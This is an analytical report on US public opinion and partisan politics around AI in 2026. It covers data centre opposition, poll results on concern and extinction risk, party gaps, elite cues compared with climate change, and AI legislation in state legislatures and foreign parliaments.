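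These people are not just objecting to data centres near their own homes. Only 8 percent of opponents in a poll by the consultancy Milltown knew of one nearby, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Concern about AI may also matter more than open-ended answers suggest. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* found that opposition fell from 57 to 38 percent when a proposed data centre came with AI safety rules. However, the institute campaigns for such rules, and respondents might have welcomed almost any safeguard.

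### What happens when a project is cancelled or pays its way?

Opposition to data centres can continue after a project is cancelled, even though the local group loses its most immediate reason to meet. Most opponents have no data centre nearby, so a cancellation would not remove their reasons for opposing one. Some towns have also restricted data centres before anyone proposed one, which shows that the politics no longer depends on a particular project. Data Center Watch reports that statewide organisations and national campaigners are joining the local groups, and they can carry on when a local group disbands.

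Compensation would win over many people, but it would have to be large. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which would cover a $10 rise in monthly bills for 83 years. People often inflate their answers to hypothetical questions about money, but a figure this high suggests that they want compensation for much more than electricity. Another 22 percent of non-supporters, or about 18 percent of everyone surveyed, would want more than $1 million or would refuse any amount, and a group that size could easily fill a hearing or bring a lawsuit.

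Promises to cover costs have not calmed the opposition so far. In March 2026 Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies pledged to build their own energy infrastructure so that households would not pay for it, but opposition rose over the following months. Binding rules might do better. In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned, 57 percent of voters preferred clear rules on transparency, community input and bills, while 23 percent preferred a moratorium on all new data centres. Milltown found 49 percent support for a moratorium when it did not offer rules as an alternative. Much of the support for a moratorium may therefore come from people who would accept rules instead.

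The local movement could therefore outlast many individual projects without turning against advanced AI. If safety advocates asked it to support a pause in AI development, they would risk losing the heavy AI users who oppose data centres but are fairly relaxed about AI. A call for more regulation would be easier to agree on, since 68 percent of Americans and 58 percent of Republicans said in an Annenberg survey that the government has done too little to regulate AI.

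## Is the public already divided into camps?

The American public isn't divided into camps, at least not yet. Most Americans in both parties are worried about AI, and hardly anyone in either party wants it to develop faster. But Democrats are now more worried than Republicans, and on some questions the two parties differ by more than 20 percentage points.

### How worried are people?

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that asked about AI in different ways. It leaves out opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up to answer, because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, while the Pew Research Center got 3 percent with a randomly recruited panel. All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones, so a single slanted question can't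 explain the result.

In Pew's June 2026 survey, one of the five, 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. That is a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Strong feelings were even more lopsided in an October Ipsos survey, in which 17 percent said AI was extremely bad for society and 2 percent said it was extremely good.

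Most Americans also think AI is moving too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64 percent said so and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), from the same month, found that 30 percent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development.

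Quinnipiac ran that poll shortly after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figures. But the warnings seem to have had little effect on general opinion, since 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March.

People in many other countries feel more positive about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. Fear for the future tended to be greater in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). But a separate Pew survey of 37 countries found pessimism about both jobs and inequality, according to *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). If AI does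 cause job losses, opposition could grow in countries where people now feel positive about it.

### How many people fear extinction?

The share of Americans who see AI as a threat to human survival ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending on the question. When Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned. When the polling firm YouGov asked about concern that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, 41 percent were concerned, although a question covering every technology should, on its subject alone, have drawn more concern than one about AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of registered voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

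These results can be consistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can honestly tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell Jain's pollsters that extinction is unlikely. A campaigner who quotes the 73 percent as the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe is misreading it.

Most worried people also do not share the safety advocates' main fear, that people will lose control of AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent said they were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so.

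### How far apart are the parties?

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, they were about 15 points more likely to be more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, as Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* showed. A year later the share of Democrats had risen to 56 percent, while the share of Republicans had hardly changed, at 49 percent.

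Pew's question is very general, and more specific questions often produce larger gaps. Three figures in the table come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full results of the summer survey that also measured opposition to data centres. Another comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| View of AI | Source and survey month (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
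|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| More concerned than excited | Roser, using Pew's June survey | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| It is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| It will have a negative impact on jobs | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| It is developing too quickly | Labow, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
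| The government has done too little to regulate it | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Its risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The partisan gap on the pace of AI may be growing. In a poll from late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of only five points. But sampling error could account for much of the increase from five points to 12, and the 22-point gap in September comes from a different pollster. The gap on regulation did not grow. Annenberg found a gap of 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer, as both parties moved towards wanting more regulation.

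The forecast's threshold for partisan sorting is a 20-point gap between the parties on the same question in polls by two organisations. AP-NORC and Annenberg both found 22-point gaps, but on different questions, and YouGov's closest match to the AP-NORC question showed a 12-point gap. The threshold has therefore not quite been met. It would be met if another organisation found a similar gap on AP-NORC's "too fast" question, provided we count that as a question about slowing AI down.

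The parties differ most on AI issues that involve something they already disagreed about. In Annenberg's survey, 58 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a gap of 21 points, compared with nine on privacy. In both parties, 57 percent expected it to help medical research. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep humans in control of AI, but Republicans cared more about competing with China and Democrats more about the environment. In a Fox News (2026) poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

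Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats also had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Republicans were running the government, so this gap may reflect views of Donald Trump more than views of AI.

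### Why this is still mostly consensus

Democrats and Republicans differ mainly in how many want more AI regulation and how many are satisfied with the current amount. When Annenberg asked about regulation, 80 percent of Democrats said the government had done too little, 12 percent said about the right amount and 8 percent said too much. Among Republicans, the figures were 58, 31 and 9 percent, which leaves a 22-point gap on "too little". The share who want less regulation, which is the accelerationist position, is small and nearly the same in both parties.

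Many adults also remain in the middle, whereas polarization would push them towards the extremes. In Annenberg's summer survey, 35 percent of adults expected the good and bad effects of AI on the country to be about equal, and another 8 percent weren't sure. Only 8 percent expected a very positive impact. Since 2021 opinion has mostly moved in one direction, towards concern, so there is now a broad consensus with some sorting inside it.

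People broadly agree that AI is worrying, but not necessarily on what to do about it, since those who say there is "too little regulation" may want anything from a ban on superintelligence to age checks for chatbots.

Most people also haven't picked a party they trust to handle AI. When AP-NORC asked which party they trusted more, 39 percent chose "neither," which was one of the listed answers, while 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half said their own was better equipped. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published within days of the AP-NORC fieldwork, put the Democrats ahead by 42 to 29 percent. But Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only if voters volunteered it, and 13 percent did. Leaving out a third answer can make the public look more divided. In all,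 71 percent of Quinnipiac's voters picked a party, compared with 44 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll.

### Do Democrats and Republicans use AI differently?

If using AI became a sign of party loyalty, a division could form even without disagreement over policy. Bloom and Makridis (2026) tested this in *The Politics of AI* using the Gallup Workforce Panel, a survey of American workers. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1 percent of Democrats used AI frequently at work, compared with 25 percent of Republicans. Democrats also used it for a wider range of tasks.

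Bloom and Makridis then checked whether politics or the kind of work people do explained the gap. Among people with similar education, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Among those who also worked in the same occupations and industries, Republicans were, if anything, the heavier users. Democrats use AI more mainly because more of them have jobs where it is useful and employers who encourage it.

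Education and occupation did not explain a new partisan gap in how people rate the risk that AI will displace them from their jobs. Through 2025, Democrats' and Republicans' answers were statistically indistinguishable. By the first quarter of 2026, they differed by 4.2 percentage points. The gap is small and recent, so it could fade.

Annenberg's survey from February and March 2026 gives some reason to take a partisan divide over AI seriously. It found that 35 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The figures aren't adjusted for occupation, so part of the 14-point gap reflects the more exposed jobs that Democrats hold. Still, people can come to fear a technology along party lines while continuing to use it in much the same way.

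### Four sets of beliefs about winners and losers

In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Public Opinion Quarterly), Borwein and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would gain and who would lose from AI. The questions covered prices, product quality and jobs, including whether AI would complement workers' skills or replace them.

The researchers used latent class analysis to find patterns in the answers. The method assumes that the population is a mixture of a few hidden types of people, each with its own probability of giving each answer. It estimates the type sizes and answer probabilities that best fit the survey data, then calculates how likely each respondent is to belong to each type.

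Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two types of equal size and three questions. People of the threatened type give the pessimistic answer to each question 80 percent of the time, and people of the hopeful type do so 20 percent of the time. Someone who gives three pessimistic answers then has a 98 percent chance of belonging to the threatened type. With two pessimistic answers and one hopeful one, the chance falls to 80 percent. The method can therefore estimate the type of people whose views are not entirely consistent.

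Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that Borwein and colleagues found four types of people. At one end are people who expect AI to help workers and bring cheaper and better products. At the other are people who expect it to harm consumers and replace workers. Borwein and colleagues describe those who see AI as a threat as a significant portion of the public.

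The types preferred different policies. People who saw AI as a threat preferred measures that delay job losses, such as restrictions on automation. More optimistic people preferred to help workers adapt, for example through retraining. The beliefs also aligned with existing party divisions, and the researchers conclude that politicians could easily exploit them.

This is the best evidence here that camps are forming, but it is weaker than it may look. Latent class analysis will produce distinct types even if opinion runs smoothly from hopeful to fearful, just as a tailor can sort customers into four sizes. It does not show that members of a type know of each other or feel that they belong together. And we can't tell from a single survey whether people chose a party because of their beliefs about AI or took those beliefs from their party.

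The study shows how a dispute could begin even though voters agree that AI is a concern. Two voters can both expect AI to destroy jobs but disagree about whether to protect those jobs or pay for retraining. If each party adopts one of those positions, equally worried voters will end up on opposite sides.

### Do users and refusers dislike each other?

Expectations about AI differ more by how much people use it than by party. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. This 25-point gap is five times the gap between the parties. The gap between non-users and heavy users was only 12 points in the spring, but the sample contained few non-users, so chance could explain much of the change.

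It is too early to call these groups camps. Even among heavy users, as many expected a negative impact as a positive one (29 percent each), and 63 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71 percent of non-users. Membership also changes. The share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent between the two surveys. Some of these people may be refusing on principle, while others may just have had no use for it that month.

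Annenberg didn't ask either group about the other, so none of this is evidence of affective polarization. A pollster could measure that by asking users and refusers to rate each other from cold to warm, or by asking whether they would mind having a close friend from the other group. Researchers already ask Democrats and Republicans these questions about each other.

The nearest evidence concerns organisations. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants judged a description of a political campaign that planned to contact people about an issue they cared about. The descriptions varied in whether a human or a chatbot would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

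In both countries, people found contact by chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. So using AI can damage a campaign's reputation, but disapproving of a campaign that sends a chatbot is very different from disliking a neighbour who uses one.

Polls show the clearest hostility towards the people who run the AI industry. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust this widespread could fuel a populist campaign, but it doesn't split the public in half.

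### How firmly do people hold these views?

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer, so we can see whether individuals kept their opinions. The usual measure is a correlation, which is 1 if people's answers in one survey perfectly predict their answers in the next, and 0 if they don't predict them at all. The correlation was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country and 0.55 for data centres.

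Some of that instability is ordinary noise. Even answers about how often people used AI had a correlation of only 0.66, partly because habits changed and partly because people answer imprecisely. But the national swing against data centres can't explain the 0.55. The correlation would have stayed at 1 if everyone had become more hostile by the same amount, so individuals must have moved by different amounts or in different directions. The 0.64 probably overstates how settled opinion is, since it is based on only 1,089 people and apparently leaves out those who were unsure in either survey.

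Many people also say they know little about the subject. In a March 2026 poll, 34 percent said they knew "just some" about AI, and 19 percent said "hardly anything" (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Those figures had barely changed in a year of constant news coverage. People who know little about AI can sincerely say that it is developing too fast and still change their minds when someone they trust explains the downsides of a slowdown.

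Uncertainty can be hard to see in the published results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16 percent chose it. The share who said "too quickly" was 63 percent, almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, but only 19 percent said the pace was about right, compared with 27 percent in the AP-NORC poll. The polls came seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent satisfaction with the current pace is indifference.

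### Would they act on them?

Jain's poll gives the most striking reason to doubt that the public is already divided into camps. Of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026, 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among the 27 percent who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, more than nine in ten (a quarter of all voters polled) did not put it in their top two.

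Some of them may not have believed their answer enough to act on it. Others may think there is nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs like his, and that he had no control over where the technology was going. People's concern about AI is unlikely to affect their votes while they feel powerless and trust neither party.

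The NBC exit poll in November, in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor, seems to contradict Jain. AI may have become more important to voters over the summer, but the questions also differ. A voter who can name only two issues as most important might leave out AI but still call it a major factor. Quinnipiac's finding that 71 percent of voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails also doesn't show how much the issue affects their votes. A Republican who wants guardrails may still vote for a Republican who opposes them, because of taxes or immigration.

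People who worry about AI still use it. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), chatbot use has risen substantially since the summer of 2024, and about a quarter of adults use one daily, although more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. Using AI while worrying about it is not necessarily inconsistent, because one person who boycotted it would lose a useful tool without slowing the technology.

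Young adults are a group to watch because their concern about AI is rising. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) attributes the rise largely to worries about jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 percent of people under 30 expected AI to harm the country, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. This 17-point gap was larger than the one between Democrats and Republicans on the same question. Seventy percent of people under 30 also opposed a local data centre. Young adults' views on the pace of AI are less clear. AP-NORC found more concern among the young, while YouGov's poll from May and June found adults under 45 more likely than older people to think the pace was about right.

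## How does a technology question become a party question?

Few people study a new technical question for themselves, so many rely on someone they trust. Political scientists call the signals that party leaders and other trusted figures send their followers elite cues. A question can become partisan through such cues in four steps:

1. A party leader takes a side.
2. The media report that side as the party's position.
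3. The party's supporters adopt it.
4. Dissent becomes costly, because politicians who disagree risk losing donors, allies or a primary election.

After the last step, supporters rarely hear anyone in their own party argue for the other side. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) explains that following a party saves voters the effort of studying a difficult subject. This shortcut is often sensible, but voters who rely on it follow their party just as readily when it is wrong.

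### Climate change since the 1990s

American environmental politics used to be much less partisan. In 1990 the Republican senator Mitch McConnell voted for stricter air pollution rules, and Jim Inhofe, then a Republican congressman, co-sponsored them. By 2015 McConnell was leading the Senate's resistance to limits on carbon pollution, and Inhofe had thrown a snowball on the Senate floor to mock concern about global warming.

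Guber traces much of the change to the conservative campaign of the 1990s against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Opponents attacked the science as well as the cost. Dissent later became risky for Republicans. When Mitt Romney, later the party's 2012 presidential nominee, accepted the basic science at a public meeting, he was warned that this was "political suicide".

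Voters also became more divided by party. In 1997, Gallup found almost no difference between the parties on whether the effects of global warming had begun. By March 2026, the gap was 54 points, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| View | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 1997 | 46% | 47% | 1 |
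| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| Human activity is the main cause of warming | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

Barack Obama and John McCain held nearly identical positions on climate in 2008, according to The Society Pages' *Are warming temperatures a scientific consensus or hoax?* (2016), yet their parties' voters were already 35 points apart. That timing doesn't fit a simple explanation in which voters copy their own party's nominee.

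Republican voters' climate scepticism may have been a reaction to Democratic leaders. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 polls with an automated analysis of news coverage, and found that cues from party elites, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in climate scepticism, including among Republicans. It also tested whether cues cause such changes in an experiment with 3,000 Americans, and concluded that people can turn against a cause because the other party's leaders support it.

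### Which steps has AI passed?

Donald Trump, the Republican Party's leader, has sided with supporters of AI. In December 2025 he ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) says the order clarified where the country's political factions stand. In August 2026 Trump wrote that communities would reject data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In another post, quoted in The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, he blamed the "Radical Left" for endangering data centres and AI. That post is an unusually direct cue to Republicans because it places their opponents on the other side of the issue.

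Democrats have no equivalent national leader, but many of their candidates took the same position on data centres. According to *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026), Democratic candidates won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on promises to restrict data centres.

The media can now report a party difference on data centres, but not on AI in general. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), using votes and public statements. Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on data centres, but the two averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) had advised readers in August not to expect clear party platforms on AI.

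Party supporters have followed these cues only partly. Democrats and Republicans differ by more than 20 points on some poll questions about AI. But Trump gave his clearest cue on data centres, and so many voters oppose a local one that a large share of Republicans must disagree with him. General concern about AI has recently grown among Democrats and hardly changed among Republicans. Democrats may be turning against AI because Trump embraced it, a backlash like the one Merkley and Stecula describe, but growing worry about jobs could produce the same pattern.

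Republicans can still dissent at fairly little political risk. On 11 November, Senator Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support a national moratorium on data centres. Less powerful dissenters have had a harder time. Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the longtime Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organised protests against data centres. Conservative outlets disavowed it, and a source told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

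Some Republicans may even have lost their seats because of their loyalty to Trump's position. Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the morning after the election as boosters. But this is weak evidence without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, which could be just as high.

### Four triggers in state legislatures

States passed AI laws well before the 2026 campaign, and the debates over them show what makes legislators vote with their party. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and on four cases of AI legislation that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. In the survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The paper identifies four things that can break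 such agreement.

How legislators define a problem can affect whether a technology question becomes a party question. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first presented it as protection against racial bias, and it narrowly passed a committee. They then dropped the requirement that the algorithms be free of bias and argued that the public should at least be able to see how the algorithms work. The Republican-dominated legislature passed that version unanimously.

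Whether an AI question divides the parties can depend on the choice of policy tool. With support from both parties, Illinois passed a law in 2019 that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires, even though it included no penalties. In the survey, 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal regulation to looser forms of oversight.

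Whether a bill divides the parties can depend on which stakeholders take part. In 2021, insurers and chambers of commerce opposed a Colorado bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing, while civil-rights and consumer groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and it won some Republican votes. Businesses can also support regulation. The bail industry helped draft the Idaho bill because the algorithms it targeted threatened the industry's income.

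Whether a technology question divides the parties can depend on which policy area it falls into. A bill usually goes to the committee that handles its subject, and it attracts that subject's lobbyists and existing disputes. Colorado's facial-recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so the debate did not become solely about crime. In the survey, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police AI outweighed its benefits. For driverless vehicles, the figures were 28 and 31 percent. Jacobson and colleagues call steering an issue towards a friendlier policy area "subsystem shopping".

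The evidence is limited. Only about 2 percent of the legislators who received the survey answered it. The sample included around 43 Democrats, so chance alone could move their percentages by up to 15 points. The insurance bill combined several triggers, including racial discrimination and a fight between industry and activists, so we can't tell which one mattered most. The study covers only cases that ended in a law, so it leaves out any bill that partisan conflict stopped.

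Even so, the triggers help explain why data centres divide Congress more than AI safety does. Data centres raise questions about energy, the environment and tax breaks for business, on which the parties already had positions. The parties had no earlier positions on the possibility that people lose control of AI.

However, agreement on safety may be weaker than it looks. Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus" in which Democrats accept a weak law as a first step and Republicans accept it to avoid a stronger one. Republicans who support a law that makes AI developers publish their safety plans might still oppose one that requires a licence to train a model.

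### Can politicians mobilize people over AI?

A politician has little reason to take up an issue if doing so makes people less willing to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested this in October and November 2024 in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They preregistered the experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data.

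The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy. Participants then said whether they thought politicians should intervene, and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions that matched the statements.

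Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |

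The pessimistic statement therefore increased demand for government action without making people more willing to sign. The other two made them less willing.

Willingness to sign seems to have fallen because many people were unsure about AI and the statements added to their doubts. The fall came from participants who had no clear view beforehand. Those who had a view mostly responded to arguments against it. For example, the optimistic statement reduced concern about job losses only among pessimists, and the pessimistic statement raised it mostly among optimists. Both the optimistic and balanced statements also made the balanced petition more popular among people willing to sign something. These results would discourage a politician who hopes to mobilize angry voters, and Battiston and colleagues suggest that they help explain why parties had avoided the subject.

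The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than these results support. Warnings about AI didn't significantly reduce willingness to sign, so the experiment gives opponents of AI little reason to stay quiet. The experiment also tested arguments from an invented politician rather than cues from a real party leader, and a Republican who is unmoved by a stranger's case for AI might still accept it from Trump.

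The effects were small, and about two months later the researchers found no lasting effect on policy preferences. Only about 3 percent of participants signed a petition, although many more had said they would. Some groups became more polarized after reading a statement, including people over 65 and people whose occupations are highly exposed to AI, a group that could grow. The experiment took place before Trump's order and most of the protests over data centres, so people may now have firmer views.

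### Left and right in 33 parliaments

Parties in many countries have begun to take positions on AI and jobs. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to identify 5,317 speeches that connected the technology with work. The model also labeled whether each speech presented AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted to do about it. In a check of 538 speeches, its classification of which ones concerned AI and work matched a human coder's 98 percent of the time.

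Left and right parties differ in how they talk about AI. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of such speeches. A speech could describe AI as both. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but more often wanted to promote AI than to restrict it. Greens were evenly split between promoting and restricting it.

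The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national competitiveness and the fear of falling behind fit these parties' usual messages better than workplace regulation does.

Parties also spoke more favourably about AI when they were in government, even after the researchers accounted for ideology and country. If that holds in the United States, a Democratic president elected in 2028 could be friendlier to AI than the Democrats who campaigned against it in 2026.

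The study covers only a small part of the dispute. Roughly one speech in 285 was about AI and work, and the analysis did not cover fears of extinction. Even among the calls for regulation, copyright and the protection of creative work and the media was the largest topic, at 36 percent. Speeches also don't commit a party to a vote, so a party that praises AI in a debate may still vote to restrict it.

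### Both American parties are divided

In most of these parliaments, the radical left and the social democrats are separate parties. In the United States, both mostly belong to the Democratic Party, so a similar disagreement appears within it. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres. In New York, state senator Kristen Gonzalez had called for a three-year pause, but Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause.

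House Democrats have had a similar argument over who should write their policy. Axios's *AI+ Government* reports that 11 groups wrote to the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, in January 2026, urging a break with Trump's deregulation. Jeffries's new AI commission had drawn attention for its leaders' ties to big technology companies.

Some Democrats want the party to be friendlier to technology. In a report, Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left group with corporate partners in the technology industry, argues that attacks on big technology companies under Joe Biden reduced the party's support among working-class voters and young men. The political scientist Kyle Saunders (2026), who discusses the report in *AIPolitics 18*, considers this the minority view among the party's policy experts. The midterms made Vorland's view harder to defend, at least on data centres.

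People on the left also disagree about how powerful AI is. Bracy's *The Critics are Right* describes a dispute over whether progressives who dismiss AI as "fancy autocomplete" are leaving the issue to right-wing populists who take it seriously.

Republicans have their own AI sceptics and enthusiasts, but The American Conservative places most of the party's elected officials in a third camp between them. These politicians favour business and usually side with the enthusiasts, although many know or care little about AI policy. They will make minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for their power. Because this camp is the largest and the easiest to persuade, its members could decide the party's position on AI.

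Three-quarters of the data centres under construction are in mainly Republican states, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026). Republican officials there can claim credit for the investment, but they also have to answer to angry residents.

Other questions divide the party differently. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, supports selling advanced chips to China. Many Republicans who otherwise like AI oppose these sales because they regard China as a dangerous rival.

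### Will the parties absorb the issue?

Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 18* that the dispute over AI cuts across party lines, with supporters and opponents in each party. In *AIPolitics 19*, Saunders argues that AI will become a party issue as trade and immigration did, by activating old disagreements. Both claims can be true if the first describes politicians and donors today and the second describes a later change.

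Whether leaders or voters drive the sorting would affect which party becomes sceptical of AI. In the standard account of how race divided the parties, leaders took clear positions after 1964 and voters followed. Saunders and the political scientist Alan Abramowitz have long argued that voters contributed at least as much, by moving to the party that matched views they already held. If leaders matter most, the 2028 presidential nominees could decide which party becomes sceptical. If voters' existing views matter most, people who favour regulating business will tend to join the Democrats, and even a nominee like Hawley would struggle to reverse that.

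Several facts make it more likely that AI will be absorbed into the existing party divide. Trump has given a clear cue, Democrats have just won an election while attacking data centres, and left and right already differ on AI in other countries. The present agreement among voters may also be fragile. Guber notes that support for environmental protection in the 1970s was widespread but not strongly held, and that politicians went back to their parties' usual preferences once public attention faded. Worry about AI is also widespread, but few voters rank it among their top issues.

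The best argument that the parties will stay mixed is that data centres affect people more directly than climate change did in the 1990s. A Republican who doubted global warming then had little personal experience to contradict the party, but one who lives near a noisy data centre can judge it from experience. Privacy could also keep the parties mixed. Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, and Republicans in Pennsylvania and West Virginia have joined Democrats on bills to limit AI-powered surveillance.

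Absorption seems more likely overall, but it will probably be uneven. Questions about how strictly to regulate companies should divide along party lines first, because they are closest to what the parties already argue about. Opinion on controlling superintelligence could stay mixed within each party for longer, since no party leader has made either side of that question a test of loyalty. Data centres are harder to predict, even though Congress is most divided over them now. If Republican politicians decide that opposing their voters is too dangerous, more will join Hawley and the gap between the parties will shrink. If Hawley instead attracts a well-funded primary challenger with Trump's support, other Republicans will learn that dissent can put their seats at risk.

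## How did earlier conflicts over technology end?

Six earlier conflicts over technology ended very differently. They involved the Luddites, the Swing riots, nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, animal research, and the attacks on 5G phone masts in 2020. One helped create a major political party, three left lasting legal limits on the technology, and people died in four, but none became a war.

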